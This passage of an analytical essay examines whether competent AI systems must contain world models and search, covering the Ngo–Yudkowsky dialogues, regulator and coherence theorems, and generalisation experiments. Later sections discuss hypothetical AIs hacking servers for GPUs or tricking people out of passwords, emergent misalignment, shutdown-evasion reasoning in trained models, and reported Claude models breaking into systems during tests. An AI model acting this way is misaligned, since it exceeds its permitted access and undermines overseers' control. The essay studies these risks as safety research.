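Ngo then gave the example of writing a poem. He might plan only a few words ahead and consider only a couple of possibilities, yet the finished poem would be highly optimised. He mentioned Demski's distinction and asked whether a footballer dribbling a ball down the field counted as searching. Yudkowsky answered that planning is one way to succeed at search. Cases like the poet's are common, and planning a few words ahead can achieve a lot when a trained ear supplies good candidates and quickly rejects bad ones.

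The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen, in a dialogue with Matt MacDermott, arranges such cases along a spectrum from a program that repeats a memorised sequence of actions to one that chooses every action on the spot by backchaining from the desired outcome. Systems in between memorise increasingly high-level patterns, which let them cope with situations that resemble their training only in the abstract. A robot might store the rule "when a corridor is blocked, return to the last junction and try another way". This rule would get the robot round the wall in the maze without a map, and round walls in new mazes, but it wouldn't help when the charger moved.

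MacDermott added that a system needn't choose all its actions the same way. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead and jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. One reason to expect such a mixture is that stored responses suit tasks that recur often and change little, while looking ahead is worth the extra computation when a situation is new, mistakes are serious and the model is good enough to predict what will happen. The method can also change within a task. Drummond and Niv note that goal-directed action takes more mental effort and may give way to habit when something else occupies the mind, so a person who has carefully planned a house move can still drive to the old address that evening.

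## What theorems prove about competence, world models and coherent choice

A robot that has memorised one maze can do as well there as a robot that plans. Tests on particular robots, rats or people can't establish what every competent system must contain, but several theorems bear directly on that question. Some concern world models, and others concern whether a competent agent must choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

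### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that responds to a system's state so as to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby measured its success by the entropy of the outcome Z,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict. According to the short statement in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the theorem is about regulators that minimise H(Z) and are as simple as possible. The response of such a regulator is a fixed function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby counted this function as a model.

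The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that it covers only regulators that aren't needlessly complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the function from the system's states to the regulator's actions may be constant. Suppose a boiler has a valve that brings the pressure to zero whatever state the boiler is in. A regulator that always opens the valve keeps the outcome perfectly steady, but nobody could learn anything about the boiler from that regulator. The outcome also has low entropy without being good, since a boiler without pressure heats nothing.

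*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* contains a repaired version of the theorem, in which every good regulator has a model but the model may be trivial. Control engineering has a stronger result, the internal model principle of Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham. Under this principle, a controller that regulates perfectly against a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a ship's stabiliser that completely cancels a steady swell must contain something that oscillates at the swell's frequency. But the principle is about perfect performance on one narrow task, whereas premise 2 is about being good at many tasks.

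### Agents that adapt to changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if its losses stay low across a large enough set of changes in its surroundings. A causal model predicts what happens when something forces a variable to take a certain value.

When a pump's speed and the needle of a pressure gauge always move together, an agent can predict both without knowing which drives the other. But if someone jams the needle, only an agent that knows the pump drives the gauge can work out that the pump will carry on as before.

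Richens and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. They found that an agent needs less knowledge for this than for a changing environment. In an unchanging plant, an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of the pump and the gauge causes changes in the other, as long as it knows how the two together respond to its actions.

### How to read a model off a policy

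The 2025 theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state exactly and can get from any state to any other. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that don't change over time. P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A world model, in this theorem, is a set of estimates P̂ of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error.

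The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. A goal is a sequence of one or more subgoals, or a choice between sequences, such as "Fix the machine in six steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm". Each subgoal is to be reached now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent need not be perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

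(agent's chance of success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible chance of success)

for every goal up to depth n. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query such a policy can calculate estimates with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.03 at depth 501. Depth can make up for poor performance. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy, but does so on goals of depth 5,001, the error for the same P is still at most about 0.03. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 51 (again with δ = 0.1) is more than six times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

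The estimates come from a series of either-or goals. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the questioner doesn't know this figure. The robot's goal is to push the door 10 times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. It must commit to one of the two with its first action. The questioner asks for this first action for each r from 0 to 10 in turn.

With r = 6, "more than 6" succeeds with probability 0.65 and "at most 6" with probability 0.35. With r = 7, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62. A perfect robot therefore switches sides at r = 7, which lets the questioner infer that P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. If the goal specifies 100 pushes, the interval is about 0.01 wide. More pushes mean more subgoals, so deeper goals narrow the interval. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much. Choosing the wrong side at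 r = 6 would reduce its chance of success by 46%, which is more than δ = 0.1 allows.

Richens and colleagues also tried to recover a world model from agents that broke the regret bound. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random movement through it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

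The requirement does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that if every goal must be met immediately after the first action, even a perfect agent's policy puts no useful limit on the probability of any outcome. A robot that wants one of two doors to open on the next push needs to know only which opens more often, not whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.51 and 0.5. Many stored responses are for one-step goals like this.

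### A model without a search

Richens and colleagues state that they proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. This matters for premise 2, which requires search as well as a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example of how much encoding a world model can differ from planning with one.

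The robot at the door could store the number 0.7, work out which side of the bet is more likely to win, make the corresponding first move and then wander at random. Since the environment is finite and connected and there is no deadline, it will eventually push the door often enough. Cifuentes proved that this strategy is optimal for goals of this kind, even for an agent that can't tell where it is. The agent reasons only at the first step, when it compares two probabilities. It never considers a route or a plan, yet the questioner can recover P from its choices. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

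The robot could even do without the number and look up its first move in a table. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that the original proof uses a number of test goals proportional to n × |A| × |S|², where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. For 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50, that product is 100,000, and any computer can hold a table of that size. The table would contain a recoverable world model in the theorem's sense but would be useless for any goal outside the test.

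A table of answers for every goal would be impossible to store, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes points out. The case for search in a very general agent rests on this storage limit, and the theorem itself doesn't establish how the agent arrives at its answers.

### Luck, missing information and patchy knowledge

Work from 2026 extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. Cifuentes extended it to random choice for agents with δ below one half. At exactly one half, an agent could toss a fair coin at every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. In the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can reach a goal without detecting that it has. If the goals instead refer to the agent's observations, the agent may be optimal and have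 no information about the world behind them.

Nayebi replaced the bound on every goal with a bound on the average, and treated each prediction as a bet between two sides. If the better side wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

Suppose δ is 0.1. When the better side wins 90% of the time, the agent can pick the wrong one at most 11% of the time. When the better side wins 55% of the time, the limit is 55%, so an agent that guesses at random would stay within it. Competence therefore requires an agent to make the distinctions that matter a great deal to the tests it faces but, as Nayebi acknowledges, not those that the goals never test.

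*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is about memory. For example, a robot may have to find the stairs in two buildings with identical lobbies, where the stairs are on the left in one and on the right in the other. Nobody tells the robot which building it has entered. If it does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must differ between the two lobbies, because nothing it can see there does. But it could remember no more than "left" or "right". To show that someone could decode a model of the building from the robot's memory, Yamin and colleagues also had to assume that the memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a further set of test goals.

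Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, questioned whether agents satisfy the original assumption. They proved that if an agent's action depends only on the goal and the current state, and the agent is less than optimal, it exceeds any fixed regret bound once goals are deep enough. For example, if an agent's chance of success at a step is 1% lower than the best policy's, and the goal requires repeating that step 100 times, its chance of achieving the goal is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the best policy's. The guarantee that the world model becomes more accurate as goals get deeper therefore can't hold for an agent of this kind.

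Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and n = 50, their bound on the error is about 0.025, compared with about 0.10 from the 2025 theorem. The examiner has to know the true probability beforehand, so the procedure is a way to test what an agent knows, not to learn about the world. In the resulting picture, an agent has an accurate model of the steps it relies on, such as logging in to a website, but may be wrong about everything else.

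An agent specialised for one task may encode even less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies policies that are optimal for a single reward. Such a policy contains only part of the information about its environment. For example, if a robot always turns left towards one charger, we can infer that the left-hand route is no worse than the right-hand one, but not how long either route is.

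### Money pumps

Yudkowsky's argument relied less on world models than on coherence, meaning that an agent's choices, taken together, don't waste resources by its own standards. His example, in Ngo and Yudkowsky's second conversation, was someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for four apples. Each trade may look attractive at the time, but the person has lost an apple. If the same trades remain on offer, they can lose one every week, which philosophers and economists call a money pump.

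A utility function U, which gives every possession a number, rules the pump out. Someone who accepts a trade only when it doesn't lower U would need

U(4 apples) ≥ U(2 oranges) ≥ U(the thing) ≥ U(5 apples),

but this person likes five apples better than four, so no such function exists.

Bets on uncertain events can also create money pumps. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for another worth a dollar if it doesn't. They have paid $1.20 and will collect $1 whether or not it rains. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's third conversation, Yudkowsky said that losses of this kind are why thinking beings treat some things as more likely than others.

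The classical theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, applies to an agent whose preferences between gambles are complete (of any two gambles, it prefers one or is indifferent), transitive (without cycles), continuous (without sudden jumps as probabilities change) and independent of whatever two gambles have in common. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

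No real mind does this perfectly, and Yudkowsky didn't think one had to. He compared it with arithmetic, where a long chain of correct reasoning ends in a statement that is true of all the numbers, though no brain can check infinitely many of them. Each step only has to follow a local rule. In the same way, he argued, a training process that removes wasteful trades makes the parts of a mind fit together locally, and the whole becomes an "imperfect bounded shadow" of expected utility. He thought a bounded mind is powerful to the extent that it approximates this ideal. This also let him count a cat as a consequentialist without finding a search in its brain.

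The comparison is weaker at one point, because a valid step in arithmetic is valid for all numbers, whereas training removes only the wasteful trades that come up during training. A system that has stopped losing apples may still lose money in a market it has never seen. Yudkowsky answered that the coherence in a brain is a simple pattern, however large the brain, and that simple patterns carry over to many new situations. The coherence theorems don't establish this claim, which is about what training produces.

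### Any behaviour can maximise something

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation of 14 September, Ngo asked what a person's utility function is defined over. He gave the example of an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour. This is wasteful if the agent's utility depends only on money, but not if it also depends on how the agent gets the money.

Rohin Shah had taken this thought to its limit in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any deterministic policy π, however senseless. Let h be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does, and define

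u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would have chosen at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get 1, the maximum. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility under a utility function that rewards twitching in exactly that way. The fruit trader also maximises expected utility if they want to make those three trades on those three days. Similarly, Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random, but that this doesn't show the agent needed to learn anything about the world.

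If utility may depend on the whole history, "competent agents maximise expected utility" excludes no behaviour, and some critics think the claim about consequentialism is empty for the same reason. The natural reply is to restrict what utility may depend on. If only the fruit at the end of the week counts, the fruit trader is wasteful and the theorems again exclude some behaviour. Training often imposes such a restriction because it scores results, such as a won game or a working program. Another restriction is to require a simple utility function. Shah's function is as long as the policy it describes, so anyone who wants to use it to predict the agent must already know the policy. A short function, such as one that counts apples, predicts choices that nobody has yet observed.

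Katja Grace replied differently in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), arguing that an agent that already cares about some outcomes has a reason to change itself if it notices that it keeps losing by its own standards. Her argument assumes an agent that cares about outcomes, which is close to what Shah said was missing. Shah accepted that people might build such agents for other reasons, but denied that coherence alone would produce them.

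### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He pointed out that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's assume complete preferences, so they can't show that an agent will be worse off for having incomplete ones.

Suppose an agent prefers five apples to four, but has no preference between a bowl of figs and either number of apples. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the figs and five apples would prefer the figs to four apples. No utility function fits these preferences, because the figs would need to have the same utility as five apples and also the same utility as four.

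Such an agent could be exploited, because it may swap five apples for the figs and then the figs for four apples. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up five apples, it keeps the figs when someone offers four apples for them. The rule never makes it choose something it likes less than another available option, because it had no preference between the figs and four apples. The agent therefore avoids this exploitation without maximising a utility function.

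One answer is that the rule fills the gaps as the agent trades. After the first swap, the agent treats the figs as better than four apples, and someone who saw only these trades could take it for an ordinary maximiser. John Wentworth and David Lorell went further in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences often has reason to close them.

For example, suppose an agent wants both apples and figs but has no exchange rate between them. Each morning a coin flip determines whether it can trade one fig for three apples or one apple for three figs. Neither trade on its own is better or worse than refusing, so the agent could refuse every time. But if it always accepted, it would gain, on average, one apple and one fig per day. By its own standards, the agent should therefore commit to always accepting, and it would then trade as if it had an exchange rate.

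This is a strong reply when the agent can foresee its opportunities, assign probabilities to them and commit itself in advance. It doesn't apply to trades the agent can't foresee, or to cases where no rule is better in every respect. Thornley is therefore right that avoiding sure losses doesn't require complete preferences, though an agent that plans ahead would often benefit from having them.

### The two halves of premise 2

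The results on general agents support the first half of premise 2, the need for a world model, provided that the agent succeeds at a wide range of goals with several steps. They guarantee only a model of the environment in which the agent pursues those goals. For Ngo's theorem prover, that environment could consist of formulas and the permitted steps between them, so the agent would not need to know that people exist.

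None of these theorems establishes that competence requires search. Cifuentes's wandering agent has a model that others can recover, but it does no searching. The coherence results constrain which choices are consistent with each other, but a planner, a lookup table or a cat's adjusted responses could all produce the same choices. Inferring search from competence requires two more premises. The first is that storing the answers would take too much space, which is true for a sufficiently general agent in a complicated world. The second is that training produces search rather than some other compact method.

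## Does training find one general pattern?

Many methods could make a system competent, and gradient descent can produce any that lowers the loss far enough. Under premise 3, gradient descent finds one general pattern before it finds many separate skills. Under premise 4, that pattern also works on tasks the system never trained on.

### Red cars and blue cars

A system that has learned to steer, brake and judge distances in red cars can also drive blue ones, since none of these skills depends on the paint. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's first conversation, Yudkowsky said that people could ask for a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to, though they couldn't expect one that drives red cars very well and is unable to drive blue ones.

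Yudkowsky found the ability itself worrying, because a small, perhaps accidental redirection of the system's thinking would be enough to make it drive blue cars.

It is much less obvious that proving theorems and manipulating people draw on the same skill than that paint doesn't matter to driving. Yudkowsky's evidence for a shared skill was that abilities had overlapped more than some experts expected. People can design cars, for example, although no region of the brain is specifically for that. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, had expected AI to need separate training in many fields. GPT-3 then generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued.

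Ngo thought that an AI could still learn some skills without others. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason powerfully but forget what it was doing after a week, because it had never needed long-term memory. Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that was trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised that a model could handle text ten times longer than the stretches it was trained on.

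### Why one pattern might come before many

Ngo also asked why gradient descent should produce a strong general reasoner rather than another system that would score just as well in training. Yudkowsky answered this question with his argument about overlapping subproblems.

Suppose a network has to run a chemistry laboratory. It must find out why a reaction failed, replace a solvent before it runs out and get time on a shared instrument. It could learn a separate routine for each job, or one shared routine that works out what is missing, lists ways to get it and tries the most promising. Say each separate routine takes up 100 units of the network's capacity, while the shared one takes up 1,500, plus 10 for each kind of job. With 10 kinds of job, the separate routines use less capacity, at 1,000 units against 1,600. With 1,000 kinds, they use 100,000 units, while the shared routine uses 11,500.

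This calculation matters only if capacity is scarce, and large networks have a lot of it. In a follow-up conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky himself described the networks inside a game-playing AI as much larger than the innate code of a human brain and full of memorised training data.

The result also depends on the path training takes, because gradient descent takes whichever small step helps most at the time. A separate routine helps as soon as it works for one job, but a shared routine may be useless until most of its parts are in place. By then, the separate routines may have reduced the loss so much that little gradient remains to change the network further. Gillen, who largely sides with Yudkowsky, expected memorised solutions to come first and general patterns to appear only after training on millions of very diverse scenarios. That is the opposite of the order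 in premise 3. Yudkowsky's conclusion can still hold, but only for systems whose training is long and varied enough.

Some recent experiments test whether gradient descent passes over narrow solutions. When developers train a language model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, it may start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise stayed the same would also fit the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, training one model on one kind of data with 29 step-size schedules. They found no run that fitted the data at least as well and left the model better behaved elsewhere.

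This gives premise 3 some support, though other training methods might find a narrow solution that 29 schedules missed. The spread is also less orderly than the car comparison suggests. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length was the main reason a few good examples seemed to cure the misbehaviour almost at once. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, the models repeatedly misbehaved and recovered. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the reason narrow training has such broad effects remains contested. The tendency that spreads in these models is to give bad answers, which need not involve pursuing any outcome.

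Even if training finds a shared routine, that routine may cover only laboratory tasks. Ngo proposed a way to estimate whether it would extend to modeling people. For an AI that designs molecular machines, he would compare the extra reward from starting to model humans with the extra reward from getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky objected that abilities can arise without being rewarded themselves. Human ancestors gained nothing from nuclear power plants, but they evolved the brains that later built them. Ngo thought this had happened only because of the genomic bottleneck, which forces each generation to learn afresh. Yudkowsky is right that Ngo's measure could miss abilities that arise as by-products. But learning engineering would produce an understanding of people as a by-product only if the two share a pattern, which Ngo doubted.

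Yudkowsky doubted that networks like GPT-3 would reach the general pattern at all. He also suggested that memorised shallow patterns might combine into a system that could engineer molecular machines but never learned enough to understand the wider world, including the humans in it. He listed this among the more plausible pieces of luck that could save humanity.

### A Minecraft player

Alexander asked Yudkowsky to consider an AI trained in the video game Minecraft and rewarded for accomplishments such as getting diamonds or slaying dragons. Would it single-mindedly pursue whichever accomplishment came next, or would it develop separate drives for useful things such as food and good tools?

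Yudkowsky said the answer depended on whether the AI was general or could only play Minecraft, and that these were "incredibly different cases". For the narrow player, which he called AlphaMiner, he imagined a design like AlphaGo's, in which a search written by programmers uses learned estimates of how many accomplishments are within reach. If the estimates favoured anything other than accomplishments, the player would score worse in training, and gradient descent would correct them. Even then, a superintelligence watching the player would see it do many odd things instead of making the best move, but people would only see it playing more cleverly than they do.

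Yudkowsky thought that a general player, one that could also learn most of what humans learn, might turn out well too, under strict conditions. These were that the training environment matched the one where the AI was later used, that nothing the AI did in training could harm its operators, that the loss captured everything the developers wanted, and that the AI's general intelligence did not exceed the human level. He knew of no task that met these conditions and would also protect the world from other AI systems.

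He called AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist". He said a program that played equally well by brute-force search would be more purely consequentialist, but over the same narrow domain. So he accepted that a system can search a great deal without searching over much of the world. However, AlphaGo's programmers fixed its domain when they wrote the search. Nobody writes such a limit into a network that learns to plan by itself, and whether training would create one is the subject of a later dialogue.

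### A six-month research project

Gillen had already argued for generality at length in a 2024 report with Peter Barnett, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. They consider what they call hard tasks, such as curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. People can describe the result of such a task but not the steps to reach it. Very few sequences of actions succeed, and the obstacles are new and varied.

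They argue that an AI that can do such tasks must work out how to handle obstacles as it meets them, because preparing for every possible obstacle in advance would take far too much computation. Like the comparison with rule books, this is a good reason for an engineer to build a planner, but a weaker reason to expect gradient descent to produce one. Gradient descent lowers the loss and doesn't search for the design that needs the least computation.

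Gillen and Barnett's other version of the argument avoids this problem because it starts from an AI that has already succeeded. They say that an AI that has overcome a hundred varied obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. They add that research requires facts and skills that don't exist when training ends. For example, scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which do difficult calculations by random sampling. A human supervisor could decide what the AI should learn next, but would need to understand the problem about as well as the AI does, so the work would go little faster than human research.

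The dialogue between Gillen and MacDermott is about a smaller task, a machine learning project that would take a person six months. MacDermott agreed that an AI doing this project has to set objectives, break them down, make plans and revise them. He asked whether it could still be just a machine for carrying out research projects. It might be able to hack into a server to get more GPUs, the chips used to train AI, but "not see any reason to". He called such an AI's goal context-dependent, because it explains why the AI runs one experiment rather than another but not why it runs experiments rather than breaking into the server.

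Gillen first took this to mean that the AI had a rule against seizing computers. MacDermott meant that an AI that learns from records of human research may learn to combine researchers' tactics in new ways. If seizing computers isn't among those tactics, it never comes up as an option, so the AI needs no rule against it.

MacDermott added that a system doesn't necessarily plan with everything it knows. A model could understand well how to break into a server without ever using that knowledge in its plans. He imagined training a broadly knowledgeable model on research until it was as goal-directed as research requires. In this scenario, the model would pick up some strategies its trainers disliked, and they would catch only some of these, but it would never begin to search over everything it knew.

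Gillen replied that such a gap would close as systems became more capable. He said that research consists largely of noticing that something is missing and going to get it. An AI that can make discoveries must have practised this in thousands of forms, and if what it learned worked only in familiar cases, it would fail at new research. It would be strange if a planner that routinely looks for missing knowledge in the outside world couldn't look in its own memory. An AI that lacked computing power would likewise look for sources, find the server and try one way in after another, whether by asking someone for access, searching for passwords or tricking a person into giving one up.

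Gillen and MacDermott also disagreed about what changes as a system becomes more capable. Gillen thought it relies more on search, while MacDermott thought it stores more and better habits and evaluations, which together produce consequentialist behaviour. MacDermott compared two chess programs with the same kind of search, one using a few rough rules to judge positions and the other using excellent learned estimates. The second plays far better but is no more consequentialist internally. Gillen accepted that stored plans and knowledge are very useful, but thought they help least with obstacles nobody has met before.

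### Is the server further from training than the research?

Gillen then claimed that in any truly novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the path to the GPUs does. He thought this was the crux, because an AI that manages those parts has already generalised further than it would need to for the server. MacDermott had no refutation and wanted time to think.

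They agreed that people's intuitive sense of "different" might not be the right measure, since what matters is how the training algorithm generalises. MacDermott's example was the reversal curse, in which a language model can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, though to a person these are the same fact. A model with this flaw would find it easier to plan to deceive Cruise using his mother's name than to deceive Pfeiffer using her son's. Gillen answered that a model may find a particular fact hard to retrieve, but its habit of looking for what it needs doesn't depend on that fact.

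MacDermott also argued that training can easily instil behaviour that doesn't serve the goal. Suppose developers train a capable agent to output only "blah" whenever its instructions contain that word. He was more than 80% confident that the agent would usually learn a simple shortcut and not start planning how to say "blah". Gillen came to agree about a single word, but not about behaviour over longer periods. If training gave an agent a fixed research style, he said, the agent might notice after six months that certain ideas never occurred to it, and work to correct this. Gillen and Barnett describe a similar failure in chess. Developers train a program to suggest moves that keep its bishops far apart, but in a later game a deeper search finds a win that brings them together.

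Gillen's argument is stronger on what an AI can do than on what it would tend to do. MacDermott said that he cared about the second, and Gillen replied that he had meant this too. But familiarity from training can also make an AI less likely to use the unwanted strategy. If trainers have repeatedly penalised it for taking computers that nobody offered it, it knows that situation well and has learned to stop there. Gillen would have to show that the general habit overrides this lesson, as the deeper search does with the bishops. He expected that it often would, but we can't settle that from how far the server case is from research.

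### Measuring how far pursuit spreads

To test the crux, researchers would need a measure of a task's distance from training that depends on the model being tested. One candidate is the amount of further training the model needs before it can do the task. At each distance d, researchers could then compare the share A(d) of new research steps that the model completes with the share W(d) of cases in which it uses an effective means that nobody offered. If Gillen is right, W should stay high to about the same distance as A, whereas if MacDermott is right, W could fall much sooner. The model would have to know about the unoffered means, because otherwise a low W could reflect ignorance. The researchers would also need the full training record, including any penalties for using such means.

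In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model in one of four text environments, then tested it in the other three. In preliminary experiments, scores in the unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. If training for competence quickly led to one general pattern, both sets of scores should have risen.

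Liu and colleagues' main results are more favorable to Yudkowsky's view. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than training on household chores did, although the chores look much more like laboratory work. Training also transferred best from the two environments that demanded the most planning, Sokoban and the laboratory. With only four environments, this correlation is weak, and training in the online shop, which needed the least planning, transferred better than training on the chores. The researchers attribute part of the difference in transfer to how much information the model had to take in at each step.

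Transfer also depends on what a model has already read. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports that skills transfer well among mathematics, coding and science, which are common in the text language models first learn from, but hardly at all from abstract logic, which is rarer there. A strategy that seems unrelated to research, such as stealing a password, may therefore be close to a model's training if the model has often read about it.

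Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the goals themselves. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using six shapes and four colours, for 276 different pairs in all. Nothing in an agent's training determined which of the two objects it should prefer.

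The agents' choices followed a pattern. Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent so that the agent should choose the higher-scoring object in a pair more often. Scores based on three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents relied on shape more than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different target. So goals carried over to new situations in an orderly way, as premise 4 suggests, but which goal carried over depended on the features that the network picked up most easily. However, the agents only had to choose a target, which they reached by the same kind of movement they had practised.

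Language models also bring associations from earlier training into new tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world always fetched the key it needed, unlocked the door and reached its goal. But objects that looked like goals also influenced it, even when they were useless for the task. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. This fits MacDermott's picture of a competent planner whose choices also depend on habits unrelated to its goal.

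If competence brought a general drive to secure the means to any end, more training on problems with checkable answers should make that drive more visible. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on successive versions of OLMo-3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave each version the same 76 tasks and had another model judge whether the answers contained reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown or copying itself. The number of answers with such reasoning was 19 before preference training and the reinforcement learning that followed, 35 early in reinforcement learning, and 9 at the end. Two judge models agreed on only 69% of answers on average, and writing about evading shutdown is different from doing it. Still, the fall does not fit well with a simple rule that more competence means more of this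 reasoning.

Larger models have used methods that nobody offered them. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems to complete a test, and found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task. The tests were hacking exercises, so breaking in was close to the assigned work, much closer than it would be for an AI asked only to do research.

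## Human evolution as the main example

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as an example of abilities spreading much further than in the experiments on present networks, which cover mazes, text games and laboratory tasks. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and for nearly all of human prehistory it acted on hunter-gatherers, who benefited from chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals. It never selected for building nuclear reactors or flying to the moon, yet people now do both with brains much like those of their ancestors 100,000 years ago. If selection on one narrow criterion produced a general problem solver, then gradient descent on a demanding task might do so too.

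### From handaxes to reactors

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's second conversation, Yudkowsky sketched how this might have happened.

1. Early gains in intelligence came from something narrow. He suggested sexual selection, with mates preferring whoever made the neatest flint handaxes.
2. At some point, reproductive success came to depend heavily on outwitting other humans, more than it ever had among chimpanzees.
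3. Outwitting people requires predicting them, so selection favoured brains that could model other minds.
4. A brain that can model other minds can also model itself.
5. This made people able to reflect on their own thinking, which did much to make their intelligence general.

The criterion and the savannah stayed the same throughout. Yudkowsky's story is a conjecture, told loosely, with handaxes as one possible starting point. In the version in *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a Scientific American article, the starting point is a specialised ability that language, music, dance and the planning of hand movements all share. In both versions, selection refines a brain for a few tasks, and that brain turns out to be useful for many others.

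Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed whether a bundle of specialised abilities could do as well. A beaver can build dams but can't learn most other things, and perhaps an AI could design molecular machines in the same way. Yudkowsky thought this possible but unlikely by default, partly because there is so much that animals have never done. Iron claws would be useful to many predators, but no species has evolved instincts to search for ore, burn wood into charcoal and smelt the ore in a clay furnace. Ngo replied that evolution also fails at things human engineers find trivial, such as spinning wheels. He suggested that animals might have evolved very differently with a little human help, and that people could likewise fill the gaps in an AI that lacked general intelligence. The absence of iron claws is good evidence that natural selection seldom produces a long chain of specialised instincts,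 but engineers can supply steps that selection would never produce.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a broader version of the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, asks why natural selection has produced planning over and over. It begins with a thermostat, which keeps a house warm without predicting anything. It then turns to a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes back out for the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions.

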